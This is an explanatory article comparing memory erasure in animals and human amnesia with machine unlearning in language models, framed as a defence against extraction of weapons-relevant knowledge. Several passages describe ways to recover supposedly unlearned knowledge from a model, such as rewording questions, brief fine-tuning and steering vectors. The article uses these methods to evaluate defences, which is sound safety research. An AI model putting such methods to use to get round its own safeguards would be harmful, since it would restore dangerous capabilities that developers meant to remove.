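# Erasing knowledge to prevent its extraction: how far targeted forgetting works in brains and trained neural networks

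## Memory, erasure and extraction in brains and networks

Targeted forgetting means removing one chosen piece of information from a brain or a trained neural network while leaving everything else as it was. Neuroscientists study it mainly in rodents that have learned to fear something. Computer scientists call their version machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information, without retraining it from the start. Privacy and copyright law drove most of the early work on unlearning. More recently, researchers have proposed it as a safety measure. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines its use on knowledge that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or break into computer systems.

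Someone can trick, bribe or threaten a chemist into revealing a dangerous synthesis she has promised to keep secret, but not one she never learned. Training a language model to refuse dangerous questions resembles the promise. Unlearning is appealing because it aims to leave the model without the knowledge. How close removal can come to that ignorance depends first on how the brain or network stores what it has learned.

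### Storage in a brain

In 1904, the zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word engram for the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain, also called a memory trace. Karl Lashley later spent more than thirty years looking for one. He trained rats to run a maze, cut away pieces of cortex and tested them again. The amount of missing tissue predicted how badly the rats did, but its location did not. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, suggest that he may have picked a task that rats can solve in several ways, or looked in the wrong part of the brain. Researchers have since found memory traces in mice, using newer methods that mark the individual cells active during an experience. Much of the change is in the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Cells that took part in the same experience end up more strongly connected to one another.

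A single memory is stored in many parts of the brain. When a mouse receives a shock in a particular box, cells in the hippocampus seem to store the place, cells in the amygdala the unpleasantness, and cells in the cortex the sensory details. The same cell can also contribute to more than one memory. If a second frightening event follows the first within about six hours, it tends to recruit the same amygdala cells, and training that weakens one of the two fears then weakens the other. This overlap illustrates entanglement, the degree to which target information shares cells, weights or internal patterns with information that must be kept. Entangled memories may still be separable, since two memories in the same cell may use different synapses.

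It is unclear exactly what would have to be destroyed to erase a memory from a brain, because neuroscientists have not settled the details of how memories are stored. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, fewer than one in ten of those they invited. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and their strengths, with molecular detail secondary, the respondents did not agree on which physical features are critical. According to the review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, there is no universally accepted definition of an engram cell.

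### Storage in a language model

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Gradient descent sets them. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A formula, the loss, turns this into a single number, which is high when the word that actually came next had a low probability. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and the training program moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

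θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ denotes the weights, L the loss and η the step size. Pretraining repeats this step over a vast body of text. Fine-tuning repeats it for less time on a narrower set of text, such as examples of helpful answers.

Each training step slightly changes a great many weights. A fact is therefore spread across many weights, which also carry slight effects of many other facts, rather than stored at one address. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made this point in Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024), saying that a model is not a repository with a catalogue of facts and that the part of it involved in one piece of knowledge is also involved in others.

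The internal activity of a network shows the same sharing. A feature is a property of the text that the network tracks, such as its language or topic. A layer of N neurons has room for only N directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more at nearly right angles. Networks appear to use these extra directions to hold more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) assumes that features are directions and derives that the number a layer can store and retrieve may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The features interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable because any one input uses few of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that superposition also makes it practically impossible to match particular neurons to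 particular features. Removing a neuron would slightly damage many features and might not erase any of them.

Researchers have induced some models to output long passages of copyrighted books word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) treats this as evidence that the weights encode those passages in some form, even though the weights hold statistical relationships rather than text in the ordinary sense.

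### Training in reverse

Unlearning starts by dividing the data into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence must stay. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which an unlearning algorithm takes the trained model and the forget set, and often a retain set, and produces a new model. The algorithm succeeds if the new model behaves like one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set.

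Gradient ascent is the most direct attempt. It flips the sign of the training step and applies it to the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

Each step of gradient ascent makes the forget text less probable. Developers often alternate these steps with ordinary gradient descent on the retain set to help preserve the model's other behavior.

"Training in reverse" describes a single step of gradient ascent fairly well, but not the whole process, because ascent does not retrace the path by which the weights reached their present values. It starts from the end of training, after an enormous number of steps on other material, and changes weights that the other material also uses. The rule also has no stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit as the probability of a word shrinks towards zero. A model that had never seen the text would give its words some ordinary probability. Too little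 ascent leaves the information in place, while too much produces a model that is conspicuously bad at exactly the text in question and probably worse at much else.

### Erasure, suppression and retrieval failure

Suppose someone asks a former employee for the alarm code of her old office, and she doesn't provide it. She may remember the code but keep it to herself. She may be unable to recall it but still able to type it when standing at the keypad. Or she may have lost it entirely, so that neither the keypad nor any hint would help.

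Keeping quiet is suppression, which blocks information that is still stored. Being unable to recall the code until she is at the keypad is a retrieval failure, because she still has the code but the earlier cues don't bring it to mind. Only the last case is erasure, in which the stored information itself is removed and no method of access can recover it. The psychologist Endel Tulving made a similar distinction between a memory's availability and its accessibility. Josselyn and Tonegawa extend this to a scale of how accessible engrams are. An ordinary reminder can activate a dormant engram, only direct stimulation of its cells can activate a silent one, and neither can activate an unavailable one.

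Silent engrams in amnesic mice show that a memory can seem lost but still be stored, though this does not show that all forgetting works this way. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, a study of people, interprets forgetting as the decay of stored information in the connections between sensory areas and a network of regions involved in re-experiencing the past. The paper presents this interpretation as preliminary, and differences between individuals are indirect evidence about how any single memory is forgotten.

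A language model can stop revealing a fact without losing it because of how the model is structured. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal patterns from the text, and a decoder, which turns those patterns into words. It then derives two bounds. The first shows that the output can carry very little information about a sensitive fact if the decoder is made to barely respond to it. The second shows that the information in the internal patterns, which depends only on the backbone, stays above a fixed minimum however the decoder changes. A method that works mainly on the decoder can therefore pass every test of the output while leaving the internal record intact. The bounds establish that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens with real methods.

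### Three levels of extraction

Extraction means obtaining stored information from its holder, and the means differ in how deep they reach.

The shallowest extraction method is asking, which includes rewording the question, changing the language or inventing a pretext. Anyone who can talk to a model can try it, and it sometimes works. Axios reported that auditors reworded their questions and got Harry Potter facts out of a model that was supposed to have forgotten them.

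An attacker can go further by retraining the model, fine-tuning it briefly on a few examples of the missing material or on related material, and then asking again. This takes either a fine-tuning service or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Barez and colleagues cite a series of studies in which a handful of examples restored unlearned knowledge.

The deepest level is reading or stimulating the inside of the brain or network. In mice, researchers switch on the cells of a memory trace with light. In a language model, they can add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal activity while the model produces its answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a steering vector, computed from English questions, that brought back some of the unlearned answers. A comparison vector had a much weaker effect, so it is unlikely that just any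 disturbance would have restored them.

How much protection a developer needs depends on which level an attacker can reach. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning mostly has to guard against extraction through questions. If it publishes the weights, anyone can attack at all three levels. A failed extraction attempt is weak evidence of erasure because it rules out only the methods tried.

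Barez and colleagues warn that a model may also rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge that it still has, such as general chemistry. Deleting every trace of the target facts would not prevent this.

### Ebbinghaus's savings

Psychologists have had a test for hidden memory traces since the nineteenth century. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus noted that his contemporaries disagreed about how forgetting works. Some thought old impressions survive intact under newer ones, while others thought they fade or break into pieces. Introspection could not settle the question, so he measured how much work it took to relearn the same material.

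He was his own only subject. In the main experiment, of 1879–80, he typically memorised eight series of thirteen nonsense syllables, until he could recite each series twice without a mistake. After an interval of between twenty minutes and 31 days he relearned them to the same standard. The time he saved was his measure of what remained. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give a simple example: if a list took 25 repetitions at first and takes 20 the next day, the saving is 5 out of 25, or 20%. In general, with L for the first learning time and L_t for the relearning time after a delay t,

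Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L

After an hour, Ebbinghaus needed about half of the original work to relearn the material. Relearning saved him about a third of the work after a day, a quarter after six days, and still a fifth after a month. He expected the last trace of the memory to vanish only after an indefinitely long time. Murre and Dros obtained a similar curve when they repeated the experiment, again with a single subject, who spent about 70 hours on it.

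Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show what the number means if a trace gains strength in proportion to study time, at a rate ν. First learning then produces a strength of νL. If a fraction f(t) of it survives the delay, relearning has to supply the rest:

νL = νL·f(t) + νL_t

Dividing by νL and rearranging gives Q(t) = f(t), so the saving equals the surviving fraction of the memory, regardless of its initial strength. Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption of proportional learning well. There is no general reason to expect it to hold in neural networks, so a relearning test on a model can show that something remains but can't reliably measure what percentage.

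### The never-trained control

A saving is evidence of a trace only if nothing else made the second round easier. Ebbinghaus said that the work of relearning should be compared with the work needed when no trace exists. He used his own first learning as the measure of the latter, but this overstates it if the learner has since become better at the task as a whole. People do get better at memorising nonsense syllables. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began, and the subject in Murre and Dros's replication went through 33 practice lists first.

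The same problem is more severe in language models. A model from which virology had been perfectly erased would still retain English, chemistry and cell biology, so it would pick up virology far faster than a blank network. Fast relearning alone therefore doesn't show that the erasure failed. The right comparison is with a control model that went through the same training without the forget set. If the unlearned model relearns the material faster than the control learns it, some of the old knowledge was still there. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* applies this standard to fine-tuning on harmless text, which ideally doesn't teach the control the forgotten content but tends to restore it in the unlearned model.

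The control also shows when deletion has gone too far. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. A model that scores 5% is choosing the right answers far less often than chance, which requires some way of distinguishing them from the wrong ones.

Seth Neel, a computer scientist at Harvard Business School, told Axios that the expense of retraining a model without the unwanted data makes it basically a "non-starter". One way to avoid this expense is to use small models and invented facts, which no earlier training data can have contained. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty such facts one after another; a typical one concerned a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when it gets cold. When training simply repeated each fact, the model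 ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. The researchers also tracked the probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the increase in that probability produced by learning remained.

Judged by questioning, those facts were gone. The 69% calls for some caution, however, because the zero point is a model trained on none of the twenty facts. Part of the remaining gain could therefore come from familiarity with the sentence format, much as Ebbinghaus grew used to his syllables. A model trained on the other nineteen facts would be a stricter control.

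### Limits of the comparison

The language of human memory applies only loosely to networks. Lemley and Cooper point out that "memorization" in machine learning is a technical term for a strong imprint of training data on the weights, not for anything like a student preparing for an exam.

Weights are also easy to copy. Every download of an open-weight model is a complete copy, and unlearning applied to one copy does not affect the others. Copying also helps research, because an experimenter can save a model, try one deletion method, then restore the saved version and try another. A brain cannot be restored this way, and even testing a memory risks altering it, because recall can make the memory changeable again for several hours.

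A computer can read out every weight of a model exactly, although superposition makes the weights hard to interpret. No such readout exists for brains. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* describes the mapping of the hippocampus at the level of single synapses as still in its infancy. One of the larger recent volumes measured about 1.1 by 0.9 by 0.14 millimetres. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists they surveyed how likely a well-preserved dead brain would be to contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, with one cluster near 10% and another near 75%.

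Finally, age means different things in brains and networks. A memory in a brain keeps changing on its own through consolidation, which stabilizes it and spreads it across brain regions over hours to years. In rodents, damage to the hippocampus disrupts a fear memory that is days old but not one that is weeks old. A model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again, so the age of a fact in a network depends on how much training came after it.

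## Animal experiments on erasing a single memory

Most attempts to erase a single memory in an animal begin with fear conditioning. A researcher plays a tone to a mouse and gives it a mild shock. When the mouse hears the tone again, it freezes, as mice do when they sense danger. Researchers measure its memory by the percentage of time it spends frozen. One pairing is enough to form a robust and lasting memory, according to *Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010).

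This kind of learning requires the lateral amygdala, a small region on each side of the brain. About 70% of the neurons there seem to receive the relevant sensory signals, but *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2013) reports that only about a quarter change their connections during learning. Removing one memory therefore requires finding a scattered minority of cells.

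### Killing the cells of one fear memory

Sheena Josselyn's laboratory in Toronto avoided having to search for the cells that stored a memory by influencing in advance which cells would store it. Her group had found that neurons compete to take part in a memory, and that CREB, a protein that switches genes on, helps determine which ones do. In normal mice, neurons with extra CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to be active when the animal learned or recalled a fear. The extra CREB seems to work by making neurons easier to excite.

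Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009), in *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, used this preference to target the cells of a memory for removal. Diphtheria toxin does not normally kill mouse cells, which lack a working receptor for it. The researchers used mice with an added gene for the monkey version of the receptor, but a stretch of DNA kept the gene switched off. They injected the lateral amygdala with a modified virus carrying two more genes, one for CREB and one for an enzyme that cuts out the blocking DNA. Infected neurons were then more likely to join the next memory, and they also had a receptor for the toxin. Three days later the researchers trained the mice, then injected the toxin, which killed only the infected neurons.

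The main control group received a virus with the enzyme but no added CREB. In these mice the toxin killed a similar number of neurons, fewer than 15% of those in the lateral amygdala, but these were a random selection, unrelated to the memory. The control mice still froze at the tone, while the mice that had lost their CREB-rich neurons froze little. The memory loss depended on which cells died rather than how many, the reverse of what Lashley had found in maze-running rats.

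The toxin kills cells by blocking protein production, which can itself disrupt a memory the animal has just recalled. In the first experiments, the mice had taken a memory test shortly before the injection. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure without the test, injecting the toxin while the mice were in their home cages. The memory still disappeared, and it had not returned when the mice were tested 2, 5 and 12 days later.

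The mice could still learn to fear a tone. When the researchers trained them again, they froze as much as the controls. Mice whose CREB-rich neurons died before any training also learned normally. When the researchers added CREB only after training, too late for the infected cells to be recruited, killing those cells did not harm the memory. Kim and colleagues, whose senior author Jin-Hee Han led the original experiment, add that a memory formed before the CREB treatment survived.

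That last control is the best evidence that the method was selective. A neuroscientist interviewed for The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life* describes it as removing one of two fear memories and leaving the other. But the surviving memory formed before the researchers biased recruitment, so it probably relied largely on other cells. The experiment shows that researchers can separate memories held in different cells, but not whether they can separate memories that share cells, such as two fears learned a few hours apart.

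Another team, led by Yu Zhou, silenced CREB-rich cells instead of killing them. The researchers gave the cells a fruit fly receptor that let a particular peptide dampen their activity. The mice did poorly on the memory test when the peptide was present but showed the memory when tested without it, as *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* recounts. In a single test, a mouse with silenced cells would look much the same as one whose cells had been killed.

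### Criteria for erasure

The oldest way to stop a mouse from freezing at a tone it associates with a shock is extinction, which means playing the tone repeatedly without the shock. The fear fades, but it can return with time (spontaneous recovery), after the animal meets the frightening stimulus again (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear (renewal). Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, use all three to test whether a memory is gone. Extinction in adult animals generally fails these tests because the animal forms a second memory that competes with the first. In *Input associativity underlies fear memory renewal*, mice that had stopped freezing in one box froze again in the box where they had been shocked, and the amygdala cells active during the original learning became active again.

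The neuroscientist John Lisman proposed a stricter test in *Criteria for identifying the molecular basis of the engram (CaMKII, PKMzeta)* (Lisman, 2017). The experimenter first lets the memory form, so that the treatment cannot simply have prevented learning, then disrupts the suspected storage mechanism, removes the disrupting agent, and tests again. If the treatment had only blocked the expression of the memory, the memory should return because its store survived. If it does not return, the animal must also show that it can learn the same thing again, because the treatment may have damaged the tissue.

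Lisman's last step tests only whether the animal can relearn, whereas Ebbinghaus's savings test measures how quickly it does. If a memory has been erased, the animal should be able to relearn it, and should take as long as an animal learning it for the first time.

The experiment by Han and colleagues does well on most of these tests. Kim and colleagues report no sign of spontaneous recovery or renewal, and the mice could learn again. The evidence on savings is weaker. Josselyn compares how much the mice froze after retraining, but a normal mouse learns from one pairing, so a high final score is little help in judging whether a remnant of the memory made relearning faster.

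Cell death also complicates Lisman's distinction between storage and expression. Removing the toxin does not bring the neurons back, so a memory stored partly elsewhere could remain unexpressed forever because the cells it needs are dead. Josselyn acknowledges that the fear memory probably involves a broader network and calls the dead neurons an essential part of it. Han and colleagues are also cautious, writing in their abstract that the persistent loss "suggests" permanent erasure.

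### Blocking reconsolidation

After recall makes a memory changeable, the brain has to stabilise it again, a process called reconsolidation. In 2000, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux reported that fear memories need new proteins in the amygdala to reconsolidate. The experimenter trains an animal to fear something, later reminds it of the fear, and then gives it a drug that stops cells from making proteins. At a later test, the animal no longer shows the memory.

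Anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, appears to work by preventing the repair of a memory after recall. Guo and colleagues describe experiments in which recall triggered protein breakdown in the hippocampus, and others in which a drug that blocks protein breakdown protected a memory from anisomycin. If recall does not first destabilize the memory, blocking protein synthesis has little to disrupt.

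Recall also makes the method selective without tagging cells in advance, since the reminder selects the target memory. Ordinary activity does not seem to have the same effect. Sossin (2018) points out in *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* that sights and sounds activate the brain's sensory circuits all the time without leaving them open to disruption.

Researchers agree less about what the drug removes. Sossin interprets the loss as erasure of the synaptic changes made by learning, but he acknowledges that the treatment may instead alter the surrounding circuit and leave the original changes in place, as extinction does. To settle the question, researchers would have to examine the strengthened synapses before and after the treatment and compare them with other synapses on the same neurons. Nobody had done this in a vertebrate when he wrote. The evidence he cites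 for weaker synaptic input after blocked reconsolidation is mainly correlational.

A drug-free version replaces the inhibitor with extinction training. Marie Monfils and colleagues trained rats to fear a tone, played the tone once the next day, and began extinction 10 minutes, 1 hour or 6 hours later. With the two shorter delays, the fear did not return in tests of spontaneous recovery, reinstatement or renewal. The timing matters because the recalled memory is still unstable at the shorter delays. Guo and colleagues treat the result as erasure, though they say it remains unclear why the method works. In mice, it worked on day-old fears but not on month-old ones. Passing all three tests is stronger evidence of erasure than a single failure to freeze, but the tests measure only behaviour, so they could miss a memory trace that ordinary cues no longer activate.

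### ZIP and the molecules of storage

The proteins at a synapse last about a week or less, so a memory that lasts for years needs some mechanism that persists as they are replaced. One candidate is an enzyme called PKMzeta. Neurons make more of it after learning, and it is active without a continuing signal. On one theory, it also promotes its own production and so keeps the synapse strong after the original molecules are gone.

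ZIP is a short protein fragment designed to block PKMzeta. In 2006, researchers injected it into the hippocampus of rats that had learned to avoid a place where they received shocks. The rats lost the memory and still had not regained it long after the injection. ZIP was probably gone by then, so the result seemed to pass the hardest part of Lisman's test.

Later findings undermined the explanation. Two groups bred mice without the PKMzeta gene and found that they learned and remembered almost normally. ZIP still affected the synapses of these mice, so it must have acted on something else. Another group measured PKMzeta activity in living cells and found that ZIP barely inhibited it. The doses used in live animals were also several orders of magnitude higher than those needed in slices of brain tissue. Other studies found that ZIP could be toxic to neurons.

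Supporters of PKMzeta answered that a related enzyme takes over in mice born without PKMzeta. More specific genetic methods gave them some support, because reducing PKMzeta in otherwise normal animals impaired memory. In one study, the level of PKMzeta in part of the hippocampus was still 20% higher a month after training. Lisman accepts that PKMzeta has an important role, but argues that these newer experiments do not show it stores memories. In one of them, the molecule used to reduce PKMzeta was present during learning and probably during the test, so it may have interfered with forming or expressing the memory.

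Lisman favoured a different enzyme, CaMKII, and had a stake in the question because he had proposed the CaMKII theory in the 1980s. His group trained rats on a rotating platform to avoid a shock zone that stayed fixed relative to the room. Three days after training ended, the researchers used a virus to deliver a faulty version of CaMKII to the hippocampus. They tested the rats nine days after the injection, when the virus had stopped producing the enzyme. The six rats given the faulty enzyme avoided the shock zone much less than controls did, but they could learn to avoid it again. A normal version of CaMKII, which differed from the faulty one by a single amino acid, did not erase the memory.

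This follows Lisman's procedure more closely than the ZIP studies do, but six rats from the laboratory behind the theory are weak evidence. Selectivity is also a problem, because the virus and ZIP both spread through an area of the hippocampus and attack a mechanism that many memories there presumably share. Sossin argues that such treatments can spare ordinary synapses and remove only those that learning has strengthened, but there is no obvious way to make them target the synapses of one memory and spare those of another.

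### Weakening synapses with light

Optogenetics gives experimenters finer control over which connections to change. The technique involves adding light-sensitive proteins to neurons so that flashes of light switch them on or off. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues used it to replace the tone with flashes of light onto nerve fibres that normally carry sound information to the amygdala. They paired the flashes with a shock until their rats feared the stimulation.

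The researchers then used one pattern of light to lastingly weaken the same synapses (long-term depression), and the rats no longer showed the memory. A second pattern lastingly strengthened the synapses (long-term potentiation), and the fear returned. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the memory as inactivated and then reactivated.

The fear could have returned for two reasons. Weakening may have left a trace of the memory that the later strengthening made usable again, or the strengthening may have written the association back into a pathway that the researchers already knew. Comparing the trained rats with rats that received the same light but had never learned to fear it would distinguish between these explanations. If the strengthening pattern failed to make those rats fearful, something in the trained rats had survived the weakening. Without that comparison, the result does not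 show that the memory was erased.

The treatment was selective for one pathway, but it is less certain that it was selective for one memory. Sossin notes that the experiments do not show that only the synapses strengthened by learning were weakened, since many forms of synaptic depression can occur at synapses that play no part in a given memory. He mentions one form that may be limited to recently strengthened synapses, which would make it better suited to erasing a single memory.

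### Editing the Arc gene

A more recent technique edits a gene's epigenetic marks without altering its sequence. These chemical marks on DNA and its packaging make the gene easier or harder for cells to use. Johannes Gräff's group at EPFL in Lausanne edited the marks on *Arc*, a gene that helps neurons adjust their connections. They did this only in engram cells in the hippocampus, which they had tagged by their activity.

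Researchers used tools based on CRISPR, a system that guides proteins to a chosen stretch of DNA. One tool packed the control region of the gene *Arc* more tightly and turned the gene down, while another opened the region and turned the gene up. The researchers trained mice to associate a place with a mild shock. According to Neuroscience News' *Epigenetic Switch to Turn Memories On and Off Created*, silencing *Arc* prevented learning and raising its activity strengthened the memory. The editing also worked on consolidated memories that were several days old.

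The group had built in a way to undo the editing, and using it restored the weakened memory in the same animal. By Lisman's test, silencing *Arc* had therefore suppressed the memory. The paper's abstract describes regulating "memory expression", which fits the result better than the news summary's references to erased memories. The method acts on one gene in a tagged group of cells, but we can't tell from this selectivity how it would affect other memories that use those cells.

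### Memories that returned

For decades, researchers took amnesia after a protein-synthesis inhibitor as a sign that the memory had never consolidated. Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues tested this in 2015 using mice whose hippocampal neurons made a light-sensitive channel when active, unless the mice were eating food that contained an antibiotic. The researchers withdrew the antibiotic and gave the mice a shock in a particular box, so that light could later activate the neurons involved in forming the new memory. They then injected anisomycin, a protein-synthesis inhibitor.

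The mice did not freeze normally when they were put back in the box, but they did freeze when the researchers shone light on the tagged cells. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan (2018), in *United states of amnesia*, describe the recovered fear as specific to the original context and conclude that the information was inaccessible, not lost. They report similar recoveries in mice bred to model early Alzheimer's disease. In both cases, a test with natural cues would have detected no memory, but a researcher with access to the right cells could retrieve it.

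Some researchers took the result as evidence that memories do not depend on synapses, because the drug had prevented the usual strengthening of synapses onto the engram cells. Sossin disagrees because the engram cells were still more strongly connected to one another, which is itself a synaptic change. The drug also cannot have stopped all protein production, since the cells still made the light-sensitive channel. He thinks the drug blocked the changes that let the box activate the cells but spared others that maintained the memory.

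The finding also bears on reconsolidation. An inhibitor given after initial learning left a memory that light stimulation could still retrieve, so a similar drug given after recall might do the same. Ruling this out would require the same kind of stimulation test.

Researchers found a different remnant in *Aplysia*, a sea slug with a simple nervous system. After repeated painful stimuli, the animal withdraws more strongly from a harmless touch, partly because the synapses between its sensory and motor neurons have become stronger. Researchers can grow these neurons in a dish and strengthen the synapses in the same way with serotonin. Giving a reminder and then blocking protein synthesis removes the extra strength in the dish and the stronger reflex in living animals.

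This is direct evidence from the synapses, which the vertebrate studies lacked, and by that measure the memory was gone. Yet Chen and colleagues (2014), working in David Glanzman's laboratory, found that the neurons had not returned to their untrained state. According to Sossin, marks that learning had left in the cell nucleus could still change how readily the neuron later formed a memory. He calls this a form of savings that does not depend on synapses.

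Researchers disagree about what the nucleus could have preserved. Some have cited the *Aplysia* work as evidence that the nucleus stores the memory itself. Sossin doubts this because a mark in the nucleus affects the whole cell and cannot specify which of the cell's many connections should be strong. He thinks the remnant makes learning easier but does not contain everything the animal learned. If he is right, an extractor would get little from reading the marks alone, but one who could also retrain the animal might recover the memory with less training than teaching it from scratch would take.

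Ordinary forgetting can also leave a recoverable trace. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) tested memory using mice's tendency to explore new objects more than familiar ones. They let mice explore a pair of objects and later replaced one. After a day, the mice spent more time with the new object, but after two weeks they divided their time about equally, which the researchers took as forgetting. The tagged engram cells were still present in similar numbers, but fewer became active during the test, and they had fewer and smaller spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit.

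The researchers then shone light on the engram cells for three minutes just before the two-week test. The eight mice that received the light preferred the new object again, while the eleven that did not receive it showed no such preference. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.04), and its confidence interval ran from almost zero to a substantial effect. On its own, this would be weak evidence that the memory was intact.

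The team's reminder experiment gives stronger evidence. Five forgetful mice spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test, and they then preferred the new object, unlike eleven mice that got no reminder. To check whether those five minutes had simply taught the mice the objects afresh, the researchers gave untrained mice the same five minutes and tested them an hour later. These mice showed no preference. This relearning test, with its never-trained control, points to something left over from the first training. The groups were small, but here the difference was clear.

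A mouse that explores both objects equally may not have forgotten the old one. In another of their experiments, mice that repeatedly visited the empty training box also stopped preferring the new object, but they explored both objects more than the controls did. The researchers acknowledge that the old object may have become interesting again because the mice no longer expected it there. They also accept that other kinds of forgetting may involve real loss of the engram.

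These recoveries make an animal's failure to show a memory in a behavioural test seem weaker evidence of erasure than it did in 2009. According to The Transmitter, researchers first reactivated a memory artificially in mice three years after Han and colleagues' work. Dead cells cannot respond to light, but later researchers could in principle tag other parts of the same trace, in the hippocampus or cortex, and test whether stimulating them brings back the fear.

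### Why fear memories are a favourable case

A mouse's fear of a tone is unusually easy to target. The mouse learns one association in one session, at a time the researcher chooses, and expresses it as a movement that a computer can score. Decades of work had already identified a brain region the memory depends on. According to the review *Dynamic memory engrams* (2025), other memories can rely on several regions at once, and the combination varies with the kind of memory.

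The cell-specific methods also need preparation before the memory exists. Han and colleagues injected their virus three days before training, and O'Leary and colleagues withdrew the antibiotic from the food 36 hours before. Without such preparation, finding the cells is much harder. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, note that nobody can identify engram cells unambiguously before the animal recalls the memory. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan point out that a doctor is not usually present when a patient's memory forms, so cannot label its cells then. Blocking reconsolidation does not need this preparation, but the animal or patient must recall the memory at the right moment.

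Finally, freezing shows only part of what a mouse remembers. Han and colleagues killed cells in a region that deals mainly with the emotional side of an experience. A mouse that no longer freezes may have lost its fear of the tone but still retain, elsewhere in the brain, some record that the tone and the shock came together. Losing the fear could be enough for a patient with a traumatic memory. Keeping a dangerous fact from someone who wants to extract it would require removing the record too, and a freezing test cannot show whether the record is gone.

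## Human amnesia, treatment trials and deliberate suppression

Researchers cannot kill chosen cells in a person's amygdala to see which memories disappear, so the human evidence on targeted forgetting comes from patients with brain injuries, medical treatments that affect memory, and volunteers who try to keep a memory out of mind. Unlike mice, people can say what they remember, so a researcher can check separately whether someone still fears a thing and whether she still knows the facts about it.

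### Ribot's law

In 1881, the French psychologist Théodule Ribot reported that people with brain damage tend to lose recent memories and keep older ones, a pattern now called Ribot's law or Ribot's gradient. He also found that as patients recovered, their older memories tended to return first. Memories that return must have survived the injury in some form, so at least part of the loss was a retrieval failure.

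The most famous amnesic patient is Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy, and he could form almost no lasting memories afterwards. When researchers later tested his memory for different decades, he did worst on the most recent ones, as Ribot's law predicts, but those decades came after the operation, so he may never have learned the material. Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024), in *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, point out that his scores for the years before the surgery show no memory loss.

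Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) allows a cleaner test because doctors schedule it. It treats severe depression by passing a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure, and it often disrupts memory. Squire, Slater and Chace (1975), in *Retrograde amnesia*, asked patients about television programmes that had run for only one season. Before treatment, the patients remembered recent programmes best. Afterwards, they had trouble remembering programmes from the last few years but remembered older ones about as well as before. Follow-up studies by Squire's group found that much of the lost memory came back over the next several months.

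In 2002, the psychologist Alan Brown combined many studies of amnesia. Patients scored about 48% as well as healthy people on material from the most recent decade and about 73% as well on material four or five decades old. Ketonis and colleagues object that some of these patients had progressive diseases and, like H.M., may never have formed the recent memories. When Ketonis and colleagues reanalysed the literature using only patients whose amnesia had a clear starting point, 68% of the data from tests that compared decades did not fit Ribot's pattern.

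Even so, when they applied Brown's method to their own data, the gap between patients and healthy people narrowed with the age of the memory in eight of nine tests. The two results are compatible because the gap can narrow simply because healthy people also forget old events. In recall of public events, for example, patients' scores fell by about 3 percentage points per decade and healthy people's by 12. This result was fragile, since leaving out extreme scores for the oldest events restored the usual pattern.

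Ribot's pattern was more common after damage to the hippocampus or the temporal lobes, the regions most closely tied to memory for facts and events. After damage elsewhere, patients often had equal trouble with memories of all ages, which Ketonis and colleagues interpret as a problem with retrieval. Results are also mixed in mild cognitive impairment, a decline that often precedes dementia. According to the review *Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)*, seven of thirteen studies of personal memories found Ribot's pattern, three found no effect of the memories' age and three found the reverse.

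Case reports are a weak basis for conclusions about erasure. Some of the tests that Ketonis and colleagues collected involved only one or two patients. Researchers had usually not tested these patients before the injury, so they had to estimate what the patients once knew from other people's scores. A low quiz score also doesn't show whether a memory is gone or the patient can't retrieve it. And because an injury doesn't affect just one memory, even the complete loss of a memory would not show that anyone could remove it selectively.

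### Why older memories survive

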